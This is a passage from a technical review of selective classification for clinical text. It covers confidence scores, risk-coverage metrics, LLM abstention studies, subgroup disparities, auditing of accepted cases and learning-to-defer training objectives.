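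- margin: the highest class probability minus the second highest
- entropy: −Σ p_c log p_c, where a higher value means more doubt

With two classes, top probability, margin and entropy depend only on how far p is from 0.5, so they rank cases identically. With more classes, they can disagree. Suppose a classifier sorts notes into three diagnoses and gives one note probabilities of 0.52, 0.24 and 0.24, and another 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01. The first note ranks as more confident by top probability and by margin (0.28 against 0.01). The second ranks as more confident by entropy, where lower means more confident (0.74 against 1.03), because one of its diagnoses has a probability close to zero.

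Temperature scaling is a common way to correct overconfident probabilities. It divides the network's raw outputs by a number T, chosen on validation data, before converting them to probabilities. In a binary task, this replaces the odds with odds^(1/T), which lowers confidence when T is above 1 but keeps cases in the same order of confidence. With T = 2, for example, scores of 0.98, 0.80 and 0.50 become 0.88, 0.67 and 0.50.

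Whether temperature scaling changes which notes are withheld depends on the abstention rule. A rule that accepts notes with a confidence of at least 0.8 accepts six of the ten notes above before scaling and two afterwards. A clinic with time to review four notes withholds the same four before and after, because scaling doesn't change the ranking. Temperature scaling therefore can't fix the badly ranked false alarms, although it might give the team more accurate confidence scores.

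With three or more classes, temperature scaling can change how notes rank by confidence. At T = 2, the top probability falls from 0.52 to 0.42 for the first three-class note but only from 0.50 to 0.47 for the second, so the second now ranks higher. The predicted classes don't change. This re-ranking is a side effect and may help or hurt. Rabanser identifies five sources of the gap between a real selective classifier and one that always withholds its errors first, and concludes that calibration alone can't fix ranking errors.

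### Repeated passes, ensembles and distance

A single set of probabilities can't distinguish an ambiguous note from an unfamiliar one. Monte Carlo dropout tries to do so by running the network several times on the same note. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, and leaving it on afterwards makes each pass give slightly different probabilities. Let p̄ be the average over the passes. Common scores are

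- the highest average probability: max p̄_c
- the variance of each class probability across passes, averaged over the classes
- BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement): the entropy of p̄ minus the average entropy of the single passes

Suppose four passes all give one note a probability of 0.70, but give another note 0.95, 0.45, 0.95 and 0.45. Both average 0.70, so a score based on the average treats them alike. Variance and BALD are zero for the first note because every pass gives the same uncertain prediction. They are positive for the second because the prediction changes with which parts of the network are switched on.

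An ensemble applies the same formulas to several separately trained networks. This multiplies the computation needed for training, which Rabanser avoids by comparing checkpoints saved during a single training run.

Distance methods instead check how far a note lies from the training data. The network turns each note into a vector h. If μ_c is the average vector of training notes in class c, and Σ describes how the vectors spread around those averages, the Mahalanobis distance score is

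min over c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c).

A note in an unfamiliar format can be far from every class even when the top probability is 0.99. Distance can help identify such a note, but not one that is ambiguous despite being close to the training data. Hybrid scores therefore combine distance with class probabilities.

### The risk-coverage curve

A risk-coverage curve shows how well a confidence score works at every level of coverage. It plots the error rate among accepted cases as they are added one at a time, from most to least confident. In the table below, score A is the confidence from the ten notes, with errors in fourth and fifth place. Score B is an alternative that puts the same two errors first and last. The last two columns give accepted errors as a share of all cases, which *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues,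 2024) calls generalised risk.

| Coverage | Selective risk, A | Selective risk, B | Generalised risk, A | Generalised risk, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 30% | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 40% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 60% | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 70% | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 80% | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
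| 90% | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 100% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The usual summary is the area under the selective risk curve (AURC), where lower is better. Averaging the columns gives A a much lower AURC than B, 0.194 against 0.303, even though B ranks its errors better, with an error-ranking ROC-AUC of 0.5 against 0.375. B's AURC is high because of one error at the top of its list, which makes its selective risk 100% at 10% coverage and 50% at 20%. If A made a third error, in sixth place, it would still rank its errors worse than B and would also be less accurate, but its AURC of 0.259 would still be lower than B's.

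Traub and colleagues propose the area under the generalised risk curve (AUGRC) instead. Joining the points with straight lines from zero gives 0.12 for A and 0.10 for B, the right order. In general,

AUGRC = (1 − error-ranking ROC-AUC) × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + ½ (1 − accuracy)².

The first term falls as the error ranking improves and the second depends only on accuracy, so improving either one lowers the total. The paper also describes AUGRC as the probability that, of two random cases, either both are errors or only one is and it has the higher confidence, but by the formula AUGRC is half that probability. Generalised risk, which is coverage times selective risk, equals the system's error rate when the reviewer makes no mistakes. AUGRC is the average of that error rate over all levels of coverage, which is a more useful interpretation for a hospital.

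Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, and the three best scores differed between AURC and AUGRC on five of them. On one dataset, a method with lower accuracy and a worse error ranking got the better AURC, mostly because the other method made a few very confident errors on ambiguous or wrongly labelled images. Clinical labels such as billing codes also contain many mistakes, so AURC may well penalize a text classifier for being confidently right about a mislabelled note.

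Neither area determines which score is best for a particular clinic. With score A, the classifier makes no errors up to 30% coverage, so a team that wants to automate only the easiest 30% of notes should prefer A to B. Traub and colleagues accept selective risk at a fixed coverage for that purpose and recommend AUGRC for comparing methods in general.

### A comparison on medical text

Vazhentsev and colleagues ran the broadest test of these scores on medical text. Their main tasks were predicting death from notes in MIMIC-III (an older version of the Boston database), assigning the 50 most frequent codes in MIMIC-IV, and choosing one of 363 diagnoses for outpatient visits in a large European city. The outpatient data cover about 9 million records. They also used five Russian-language datasets for detecting depression or anxiety, each with 190 to 557 people.

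They fine-tuned a language model for each task and compared scores based on class probabilities, dropout with 20 passes, four distance or density methods, and hybrids called HUQ and HUQ-2. HUQ uses the class probabilities for familiar notes and otherwise mixes them with a distance score. HUQ-2, the team's own revision, weights the two differently. Each result is the area under the risk-coverage curve, or under a similar curve for micro-F1 in the coding task, rescaled so that random withholding scores 0 and perfect withholding scores 1. The area covers only the part of the curve where the system withholds up to half of the cases, which leaves out the low-coverage end where AURC is most misleading.

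| Confidence score | Mortality | Outpatient diagnosis | 50 codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Dropout, highest average probability | 0.48 | 0.44 | −0.23 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.37 | −0.06 | 0.26 |
| HUQ with robust density estimation | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| HUQ-2 with Mahalanobis distance | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.34 |

No score was best on every task. Dropout was best for mortality (0.49 with the variance or BALD score) but worse than random withholding for codes. Distance alone was useless on outpatient visits. The hybrid scores were the most dependable, though they need labelled validation data to set their weights, and the outpatient figures come from a single trained model. The highest class probability requires no extra computation and was always within 0.11 of the best score.

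The mortality results for margin and entropy probably reflect an error in the calculation. The paper gives −0.27 for both but 0.38 for the highest probability, and with two classes all three scores have to produce the same ranking, as they do on all five mental health datasets.

The mental health results are too noisy to rank the methods. On the depression essays, the highest class probability scored 0.53 (standard deviation 0.13 across training runs) and the best hybrid scored 0.57 (standard deviation 0.07). On one anxiety dataset, the highest class probability scored −0.29, meaning that withholding the least confident predictions did worse than withholding predictions at random.

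For diagnosis coding, Vazhentsev and colleagues also tried withholding single codes instead of whole notes. Accuracy on the remaining decisions rose steadily as the system withheld more. Micro-F1 rose when the system withheld about 10% of decisions but dropped when it withheld more. The researchers attribute the drop to poorly calibrated probabilities for individual codes, which cause a shared threshold to discard too many true positives. The rarity of positives probably contributes, because each record has about five of the 50 codes. The most confident decisions are therefore mostly correct predictions that a code is absent, which F1 does not count.

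### Confidence scores for large language models

Vazhentsev and colleagues did not test large language models, which generate an answer instead of assigning a probability to each class. A team can still get a confidence score from these models in several ways.

A confidence score can be calculated from the probability the model assigns to each token (a word or part of a word) it writes. The score can be the average of these token probabilities or the sum of their logarithms. If the answer is a single "yes" or "no", the score is close to a class probability. In a long answer, much of the score reflects the choice of wording. Some companies withhold these probabilities, as OpenAI does for its reasoning models.

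**Stated confidence.** The team asks the model how sure it is, usually in a second request that includes the answer.

To measure **agreement across samples**, the team asks the model the same question several times with some randomness. If eight of ten answers are "reaction", agreement is 0.8. To compute semantic entropy, the team groups the answers by meaning and calculates −Σ s log s, where s is the share of answers in each group. The result is 0.50 here if the other two answers share a meaning, and it would be 0 if all ten agreed.

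Testoni and Calixto (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, compared these scores for ten open models on 1,810 exam questions from eleven health specialties. Semantic entropy, computed from ten answers per question, was the best overall at both ranking errors and calibration, while the token-based scores did poorly at both. For the two reasoning models in the study, a small regression performed nearly as well as semantic entropy using only one answer per question. Its inputs were the length of the reasoning, the number of self-directed questions and the number of times "Wait" appeared. The regression predicts errors and, unlike the other scores, must be trained on labelled answers.

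Models with better error ranking were not consistently better calibrated. The smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, had the best error-ranking ROC-AUC but some of the worst calibration, and it answered only about half of the obstetrics questions correctly. Error-ranking ROC-AUC does not measure accuracy, so it is a poor basis for choosing between models. Suppose one model is 51% accurate with an error-ranking ROC-AUC of 0.85, and another is 85% accurate with an error-ranking ROC-AUC of 0.75. The first has an AUGRC of 0.16 and the second 0.04, so the second leaves far fewer errors undetected even though it ranks them less well.

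Agreement among sampled answers fails as a confidence score when a model makes the same mistake every time. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) studies a system that samples eight answers to each question and looks up medical documents if they differ. With an 8-billion-parameter model, all eight first answers agreed on 746 questions from MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions, and 100 of those unanimous answers were wrong. All 746 have an agreement score of 1, so the score can't separate the 100 wrong answers from the 646 correct ones.

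Wang and colleagues looked for other signs of error by checking whether the eight explanations supported one another and by giving the model documents chosen to argue against its answer. Across their tests, the model changed 14.0% to 26.5% of its wrong unanimous answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of its correct ones. Such signals raised the ROC-AUC for ranking errors on MedQA from 0.512, which is close to chance, to 0.696, but many confident errors would still rank above correct answers.

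### Checking quoted evidence

Another approach is to make the model quote the passage that supports its label, and to accept the label only if the quote passes two checks. *Show Your Work* (Windisch, Weyrich and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the abstracts of 200 cancer trials. Models had to decide whether each trial admitted patients with localised disease, metastatic disease, both or neither, and could answer "unclear". A program checked that the quote appeared word for word in the abstract. A second model, which saw only the label and the quote, then judged whether the quote supported the label.

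The word-for-word check hardly affected performance, because nearly all quotes were genuine. The table shows macro-F1 for all labels given when a quote was required, and for only those the second model judged to be supported. The ranges cover three judges.

| Model | Macro-F1, all answered | Macro-F1, supported only | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.916 | 0.924–0.947 | 74–79% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.945 | 0.932–0.951 | 48–59% |
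| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.777 | 0.856–0.917 | 67–74% |

The check was useful for Claude, whose labels had the most errors to remove. For Gemini, it discarded around half of the labels, and macro-F1 was about the same as if it had discarded them at random. Asking for a quote also lowered Claude's accuracy from 78.5% to 72.5%.

Most of the remaining errors were trials open to both groups that the models labelled as metastatic only. A quote about metastatic patients supports that label, and a judge given only that quote can't detect the error, because the eligibility of patients with localised disease is stated in another sentence. The same problem would arise with patient notes whenever the correct label depends on something elsewhere in the record. Patient notes are also longer and messier than trial abstracts, so these figures may not apply to them.

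### Do language models abstain when they should?

A simpler option is to tell the model that it may decline to answer. Researchers ran several tests of this in 2026, but on medical questions rather than note classification. Most of these tests remove the right answer, or the facts needed to find it, and check whether the model notices, whereas a classifier that chooses between "reaction" and "no reaction" always has the right answer among its options.

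Language models usually answer medical multiple-choice questions even when the correct option is missing. Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, replaced the correct option with "I abstain" and found that models rarely chose it, even when the question was hidden. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, removed the correct option from half of about 1,000 exam questions and told five models to abstain if no option was appropriate. The models still answered 53% to 82% of the altered questions. Instructions that stressed safety lowered the average from about 70% to 48%, while accuracy on the unaltered questions fell by about one percentage point for four of the models. Grok 3's rate of answering altered questions fell the most, from 75% to 29% on MedQA, but it also lost more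 accuracy than the others.

Handler and colleagues also tested models on open-ended health questions, using other language models to judge the answers. When a question lacked necessary details, the tested models still gave specific guidance in 73% to 96% of cases if it did not sound dangerous, and in 5% to 36% if it sounded urgent. The models seem to respond more to signs of danger than to missing information, which is worrying for calmly worded notes that omit something important.

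Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, deleted key details from exam questions and asked human annotators whether the model should then abstain. The annotators judged abstaining appropriate in 78% of cases. The model abstained in only 13% of those cases, and 71% of its abstentions were appropriate. Abstaining on random questions would have been appropriate 78% of the time, so the model showed no sign of choosing the right questions, although the paper interprets the 71% as evidence that it rarely abstains unnecessarily. The percentages are consistent with a sample as small as 49 questions and seven abstentions, which would be too few to tell whether the model chose better than chance.

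The same models' probabilities were more informative than their choices. Machcha and colleagues used them to build conformal sets, which contain the correct option 90% of the time. Larger sets generally went with lower accuracy. Adding an abstain option enlarged the sets more than deleting key details did, which Machcha and colleagues interpret as greater awareness of uncertainty. Some of the increase may come simply from having one more option to include.

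Newer models sometimes abstain. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) tested Qwen 3.8 on records of 50 synthetic patients, each with 25%, 50%, 75% and all of the evidence revealed. Across the 200 records, the model made 105 correct diagnoses and 32 wrong ones and abstained on 63, giving a coverage of 68.5% and a selective risk of 23%. When it could ask for one more piece of evidence or defer to a clinician, correct diagnoses fell by 13.5 percentage points and wrong ones by only 1.

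An instruction to abstain when unsure gives a clinic one point on the risk-coverage curve, and the model's behavior determines which point. A clinic that could not accept a 23% error rate would have to rewrite the prompt, with no guarantee that the error rate would fall. With a numerical confidence score, it could instead raise the threshold for accepting a diagnosis, but this would lower the error rate only if the score ranked the 32 wrong diagnoses below most of the 105 correct ones.

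## When confidence-based abstention fails

A confidence score that ranks errors well on average can still fail for a rare condition, for one group of patients, or after staff change how they write notes.

### Twenty-five conditions in intensive care

Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, tested abstention on 25 conditions in intensive care patients, such as kidney failure and pneumonia. The models used chest X-rays and structured records such as vital signs, but no clinical text. The main model, MedFuse, encodes the records and the X-ray with separate networks and combines their outputs into a probability for each condition.

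The team withheld the predictions with the highest entropy, recalculated ROC-AUC on the rest, and repeated this over a range of limits. Selective ROC-AUC summarises the resulting curve. If abstention removes the hard cases, it should be higher than ordinary ROC-AUC, but for MedFuse it was lower. The team also tried loss upweighting, a form of class weighting. These are averages over the 25 conditions, with calibration errors in percentage points:

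| Measure | MedFuse | With upweighting |
|---|---|---|
| ROC-AUC | 0.739 | 0.742 |
| Selective ROC-AUC | 0.705 | 0.764 |
| Selective AUPRC | 0.396 | 0.532 |
| Calibration error, all patients | 2.08 | 4.88 |
| Calibration error, patients with the condition | 49.20 | 8.36 |
| Calibration error, all patients, equal-sized bins | 2.90 | 20.33 |

Lechuga López and colleagues conclude that abstention fails because models are overconfident about patients who have the condition, a problem hidden by a low overall calibration error. They describe selective performance after upweighting as "largely unchanged", with small gains that were rarely statistically significant.

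The results in the table don't fit that summary well. Selective ROC-AUC rose by 0.059, more than the 0.034 shortfall that the study was meant to explain. It also rose by 0.044 and 0.038 for the other two combined models, and selective AUPRC rose by at least 0.12 for all three. The size of these gains is uncertain because the reported spread around each selective figure is about 0.1. But overall calibration worsened while selective performance improved, which is hard to reconcile with poor calibration as the cause.

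### What the calibration error measures

Even a perfectly calibrated model can have a calibration error larger than 49 points among patients with a condition. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a probability of 0.10, and 10 of them have the condition. The model predicts "no" for everyone with 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time, so its overall calibration error is zero. Its error is 90 points among the 10 patients with the condition, for whom it is always wrong, and 10 points among the other 90, for whom it is always right.

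If a model is perfectly calibrated and all its scores are below 0.5, the ratio of these two errors equals the ratio of patients without the condition to patients with it, here 9 to 1. Gastrointestinal bleeding affected 7.1% of the training patients, so the expected ratio is about 13 to 1. MedFuse's errors were 89.6 and 7.2, a ratio of 12.4 to 1. A calibrated model that barely distinguished patients with bleeding from those without would produce a similar ratio.

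### Why selective ROC-AUC can fall

Selective ROC-AUC is also a doubtful measure of abstention for rare conditions. If nearly all scores are below 0.5, the most uncertain predictions are those with the highest scores. Withholding them removes the positives the model ranked highest.

The effect is large for the bell-curve classifier with a ROC-AUC of 0.95. Its probabilities are perfectly calibrated, and 100 of its 10,000 messages are crises. If it withholds the half with the highest entropy, it keeps the 5,000 lowest-scoring messages, of which about one is a crisis. Abstention lowers the error rate at a cut-off of 0.5 from 0.88% to 0.02%, but it also lowers ROC-AUC from 0.95 to about 0.75 among the accepted messages, because any crisis that remains scores much like the other messages.

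*AUC-based Selective Classification* (Pugnana and Ruggieri, 2022) proves that withholding a particular band of scores raises ROC-AUC among the accepted cases. The band is where positives and negatives overlap, which need not be near 0.5. For the 10,000 messages, it runs from about 0.003 to 0.03. An entropy limit can't withhold that band without also withholding the messages scoring between 0.03 and 0.5, which include most of the crises.

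The results for individual conditions fit this explanation. MedFuse's selective ROC-AUC was higher than its ordinary ROC-AUC for all nine conditions that affected more than 23% of the training patients. Among the 16 rarer conditions, it was higher for only one, by 0.002. For acute cerebrovascular disease (such as stroke), which affected 8% of the training patients, the selective ROC-AUC was 0.560 and the ordinary ROC-AUC was 0.856.

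Upweighting raised the selective figure for that condition to 0.872 but changed the ordinary figure little. This is probably because upweighting raises the scores for rare conditions until the range where patients with and without the condition overlap is near 0.5, where the entropy limit can withhold predictions. For gastrointestinal bleeding, the reported errors imply that the average score rose from about 0.10 to 0.52 for patients who were bleeding and from about 0.07 to 0.40 for those who were not. These scores are very poor estimates of probability, but they place the ambiguous patients in the range where predictions are withheld.

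The study shows that an entropy limit around 0.5 offers little protection to patients with a rare condition. Patients with gastrointestinal bleeding got an average score of 0.10, so a system requiring 80% confidence would have cleared many of them without review. The low overall calibration error did not reveal this problem. But the study measured abstention only by selective ROC-AUC and AUPRC, not by the error rate among accepted cases, so it doesn't establish that the models were more confident when wrong. These patients needed a model that recognised the condition more reliably, or a review band that extended to lower scores, and better calibration would not have helped them much.

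### When accuracy rises with confidence

A direct test of confidence-based abstention is whether accuracy rises as the system accepts only more confident predictions. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) gives the exact condition under which raising the confidence threshold never lowers accuracy. For any two confidence levels a and b, with a below b, the cases between a and b must be no more accurate on average than the cases above b. Suppose predictions with a confidence between 0.6 and 0.7 are 90% accurate, and those above 0.7 are 85% accurate. Raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.7 then discards the more accurate group and lowers accuracy. Doku calls this an inversion zone. He acknowledges that the theorem is simple, but it is useful because a team can check the condition by sorting labelled cases into confidence bands.

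Doku ran this check on 10,000 hospital stays from MIMIC-IV. The model used diagnosis and procedure codes, not notes, to assign each stay to one of 12 care pathways. An algorithm had derived the pathways from patterns in the data, so a correct assignment is not the same as a correct clinical decision.

| Confidence limit | Coverage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 34.8% |
| 0.4 | 23% | 64.3% |
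| 0.6 | 8% | 86.4% |
| 0.8 | 3% | 93.0% |
| 0.95 | 0.9% | 98.6% |

Accuracy rises at every step, so the condition holds. But the theorem does not show how much work the system can take over. At 93% accuracy, staff would still process 97% of the stays, and about 21 of the 300 automatic assignments would be wrong.

### Missing data and missing context

Doku attributes the success or failure of abstention to the source of the uncertainty. Structural uncertainty comes from having too few examples, as with a rare diagnosis. Contextual uncertainty comes from something the model doesn't observe, such as a change over time. A confidence score based on the amount of data can detect the first kind but not the second, because a model may have thousands of outdated examples.

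The evidence for this comes from film ratings, with confidence measured by the number of earlier ratings for the user or the film. For new users, withholding the least confident 25% of predictions steadily reduced the root mean squared error from 1.057 to 1.012 rating points. When the model predicted later ratings from earlier ones, withholding 10% reduced the error from 1.027 to 1.021, but withholding 25% raised it to 1.035. Updating the confidence limits with recent ratings didn't help, because the number of past ratings doesn't show whose taste has changed. Measuring confidence by disagreement among five separately trained models worked better, reducing the error from 1.024 to 1.001.

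The distinction is useful, but the hospital data barely test it. Doku takes the steady rise in accuracy as the main evidence that uncertainty in MIMIC-IV is structural, then uses structural uncertainty to explain the rise. Measures of data quantity, demographics and admission type together accounted for only about 3% of the variation in confidence. Doku also didn't train the model on one period and test it on a later one, so the hospital results can't show what happens when clinical practice changes.

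### Better on average, worse for one group

Accuracy can rise with confidence overall but not within every group of patients. In an invented example, a classifier labels 1,000 notes from two groups and withholds its 300 least confident predictions.

| | Group A | Group B | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Errors without abstention | 80 (10%) | 60 (30%) | 140 (14%) |
| Notes accepted | 600 | 100 | 700 |
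| Errors among accepted notes | 12 (2%) | 35 (35%) | 47 (6.7%) |

The overall error rate falls by more than half, but group B's error rate rises from 30% to 35%, and the gap between the groups widens from 20 to 33 percentage points.

Suppose the reviewer gets 10% of the withheld notes wrong in both groups. The system as a whole then makes 32 errors in group A (4%) and 45 in group B (22.5%). Abstention lowers group B's error rate, because a person now reads half of its notes, but that rate is now nearly six times group A's, up from three times. A hospital therefore needs to know each group's selective risk, to find dangerous automatic decisions, and its system error, to see how patients fare overall.

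In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found that accuracy gaps between groups widened as coverage fell on five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text. In judging whether one sentence follows from another, reducing coverage to 50% raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst. In classifying hair colour in photographs, accuracy in the worst group fell as coverage fell.

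One medical example is pleural effusion, or fluid around the lung. Doctors often treat it with a chest tube, which is visible on an X-ray, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It may then be confidently wrong about patients who have fluid but no tube. A correct answer matters most for these patients, because their effusion may be undiagnosed. A text classifier could make the same mistake by relying on the phrase "chest tube in place".

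Jones and colleagues explain the pattern with margins. A prediction's margin is its confidence if it is correct and minus its confidence if it is wrong, so abstention removes the cases nearest zero. Suppose a group's margins follow a bell curve with a mean of −0.25 and a standard deviation of 1. The model's accuracy for the group is 40%, but it falls to 32% if the model accepts only predictions with a confidence above 1. They prove that for a broad family of symmetric curves, abstention lowers accuracy in any group that starts below 50% and raises it in any group that starts above. A group that starts above 50%, like group B, can still lose accuracy if it has many very confident errors. The margins in the chest X-ray data were skewed toward such errors.

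These groups combine a feature with the true label, as in "effusion, no tube". Looking only at patients who have a rare condition makes even a calibrated model appear confidently wrong, as in the intensive care study. The results are therefore not direct evidence about groups defined by age, sex or ethnicity, although the margin argument applies to any group.

*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) cites earlier findings that uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented groups and warns that abstention can then amplify disparities. If a clinic defers more of one group's notes to human review, those patients wait longer for a decision, and their care depends more on how good the reviewers are.

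Training for equal performance across patient groups can help. Jones and colleagues trained models to minimise loss in the worst-performing group, and abstention then improved accuracy in every group, though small gaps remained on two datasets. This method needs group labels during training. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) instead describes a system that sends each skin image to a clinician or to one of two models trained for different patient groups. When the models handled half the images, about 30% of those went to the model trained for the other group. This did limited harm because each model also performed adequately on the other group.

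### New templates, hospitals and patients

A model can pass all these checks and fail after its surroundings change. The type of change largely determines what goes wrong.

| Change | Likely damage | Check |
|---|---|---|
| A template adds the same sentence to every note | Cut-off in the wrong place | Score distribution and review volume |
| Only some departments use the new template | Worse ranking across departments | Old notes rescored in the new template |
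| Staff record the history in a form the classifier doesn't read | Confident misses | Random audit of accepted notes |
| A new hospital has more cases, but they look the same | Cut-off in the wrong place | Prevalence in a random labelled sample |
| A new hospital uses different abbreviations | Worse ranking and confident misses | ROC-AUC on local labels, plus an audit |
| New patients describe symptoms differently | Confident misses in that group | Audit within the group |

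Suppose a new template adds "asked about suicidal thoughts" to every message record. In a logistic regression based on words, the phrase adds the same amount to every record's log-odds, which might multiply all the odds by five. The records stay in the same order, so ROC-AUC is still 0.95. But a score of 0.02 becomes 0.09, and the number of records in the review band of 0.02 to 0.80 rises from about 780 to about 2,220. Staff would notice the extra work within a day. Dividing the odds by five would restore this model's original scores, but the phrase might shift a neural network's scores by different amounts in different notes, which would also damage the ranking.

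A team can test for this before the template goes live by rewriting a few hundred old notes in the new format and scoring both versions. If all the log-odds move by the same amount, only the cut-off needs correcting. If they move by different amounts, the ranking has changed, and the team needs labels to find out whether the new ranking is worse.

Missing evidence is especially dangerous because it can make the system appear to work better. If nurses start recording suicidal thoughts in a tick-box that the classifier never receives, the remaining text of a crisis note may look routine. The note's risk score falls, the system clears it with high confidence, and the review queue gets shorter. A distance-based confidence score might not help, since a short, routine note is similar to thousands of notes in the training data. Unfamiliar abbreviations can have the same effect if the classifier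 ignores words outside its vocabulary.

A new hospital usually differs in prevalence, vocabulary and labelling rules, so correcting the scores for prevalence alone is rarely enough. A team should measure ROC-AUC and accuracy by confidence band on local notes before using the system to classify any notes there without human review.

### Auditing accepted cases

Reviewers label only the cases that the system withholds, so their labels can't reveal the classifier's confident errors. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) studies the reverse problem, in which a decision-maker learns the outcome only for people it accepts. A lender, for example, never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. A policy can then look fair among accepted people without being fair to everyone. The paper examines predicting the missing labels as one remedy. In a clinic, that would be risky if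 the same classifier made the predictions, because it would probably repeat its confident errors.

A random audit avoids this problem. The system sends a small share of its accepted cases to a person, who labels them without seeing the model's answer. The sample has to be random, because complaints and incident reports reveal only the errors that someone noticed.

When crises are rare, a simple random sample contains very few, so sampling some score ranges more heavily helps. In the 10,000-message example, the system clears about 9,200 messages. Suppose an auditor reads 200 of the 1,000 messages just below the cut-off and 200 of the remaining 8,200. If the scores are still accurate, the auditor should find about two crises in the first sample and usually none in the second.

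Suppose the auditor finds four crises in the first sample and one in the second. Each crisis in the first sample represents 5 messages and the one in the second represents 41, so the estimated number of missed crises is 4 × 5 + 41 = 61, compared with the usual 19 or 20. Most of that estimate comes from a single message, and even when the system is working, at least one crisis would appear in the second sample about 18% of the time. Two or more would appear less than 2% of the time and would be a good reason to suspend automatic clearing. Even a single one is worth reading closely, because it may contain a new template or a phrase absent from the model's training data.

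The audit also needs enough cases from each site and patient group, with sampling rates recorded so the team can weight the results correctly. *KAISEN* (2026), which proposes a way to audit clinical risk models for gaps between groups, recommends choosing the measure according to the harm each error causes. For a system that clears crisis messages, the main comparison is the share of crises missed in each group, not overall accuracy.

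## Policies trained to choose which cases to defer

Deferring a case helps only if the reviewer is more likely than the model to get it right. A confidence score reflects only the model's chance of being right, but a policy trained on reviewers' past decisions can also account for the reviewer's.

### When the least confident case is the wrong one to defer

Suppose a clinic has four notes that may describe an adverse drug reaction. Each error adds 1 to the total loss, and each review adds 0.05. The error probabilities are invented.

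| Note | Model's error | Reviewer's error | Errors avoided by review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rash after two new drugs, no other details | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Second half of the note missing | 0.40 | 0.45 | −0.05 |
| Local abbreviation for a reaction | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Reaction confirmed in another document | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 |

When there is time to review two of the four notes, a confidence gate defers the first two, which raises the expected number of errors from 1.35 to 1.40. Deferring the last two instead lowers it to 0.92. Reviewing all four gives 0.97, slightly worse than reviewing only the last two.

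The ideal rule is to defer a case when

reviewer's expected loss + cost of review < model's expected loss.

Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, prove this for a classifier that can pass cases to a second one that takes more computation to run. They also show that confidence alone is enough exactly when ranking cases by the first model's chance of being right gives the same order as ranking them by its advantage over the second. The two orders match if the second decision-maker has the same error rate on every case, as with the perfect reviewer in Chow's rule.

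The rule also changes the cut-offs for crisis messages, where a miss has a loss of 50 and a review has a loss of 1. Suppose the reviewer misses one crisis in five. For a message with probability p of being a crisis, the expected loss is 50p if the system clears it and 1 + 10p if the system defers it, so the lower cut-off rises from 0.02 to 0.025. If the reviewer misses three in five of the vaguely worded crises, the cut-off for vague messages is 0.05. The system would then clear a vague message scoring 0.04 but defer a plainly worded one with the same score. That minimises the expected loss with this reviewer, but a clinic might reasonably decide to find a better reviewer for vague messages instead.

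The burden of review can also change during the day. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies reviewers with a queue, where each deferred case can delay the others. A case worth deferring when the queue is empty may not be worth deferring when the queue is long.

### Training the classifier and the deferral rule together

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced the term "learning to defer" for training a model to account for the person who receives its difficult cases. In its hypothetical example, a model is bad at detecting melanomas without pigment. An ordinary abstaining model would pass these cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should classify them itself.

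Their training objective is a joint loss, which counts the model's loss on the cases it keeps and the reviewer's loss on the cases it defers:

joint loss = sum over cases of [(1 − s) × model's loss + s × reviewer's loss],

where s is 1 if the system defers the case and 0 otherwise. Madras and colleagues prove that if the reviewer's loss is the same on every case, this becomes ordinary abstention with a fixed penalty. Real decisions were hard to obtain, so they tested the idea with partly simulated decision-makers.

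If each loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the joint loss is the number of errors the system makes. Standard training can't minimise that number directly. It adjusts the model's weights in whichever direction lowers the loss, but a small adjustment usually changes no decisions, so the error count doesn't show which direction to take. *Who Should Predict?* (2023) proves that minimising the number of errors is computationally hard even for halfspaces, the simple yes-or-no rules that a logistic regression with a cut-off produces. Cerebral's crisis model is of this kind.

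Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, therefore use a surrogate loss, a smooth function that is easier to minimise and has the same ideal solution. They give the classifier one extra output, "defer", alongside its labels. The outputs q sum to 1, and the loss for each training case is

−log q(true label) − [reviewer was right] × log q(defer).

The bracket is 1 if the reviewer labelled that case correctly and 0 if not. Suppose the outputs for a note are 0.5 for "reaction", 0.2 for "no reaction" and 0.3 for "defer", and the note does describe a reaction. If the reviewer got it wrong, the loss is 0.69 and training raises only the "reaction" output. If the reviewer got it right, the loss is 1.90 and training also raises the "defer" output.

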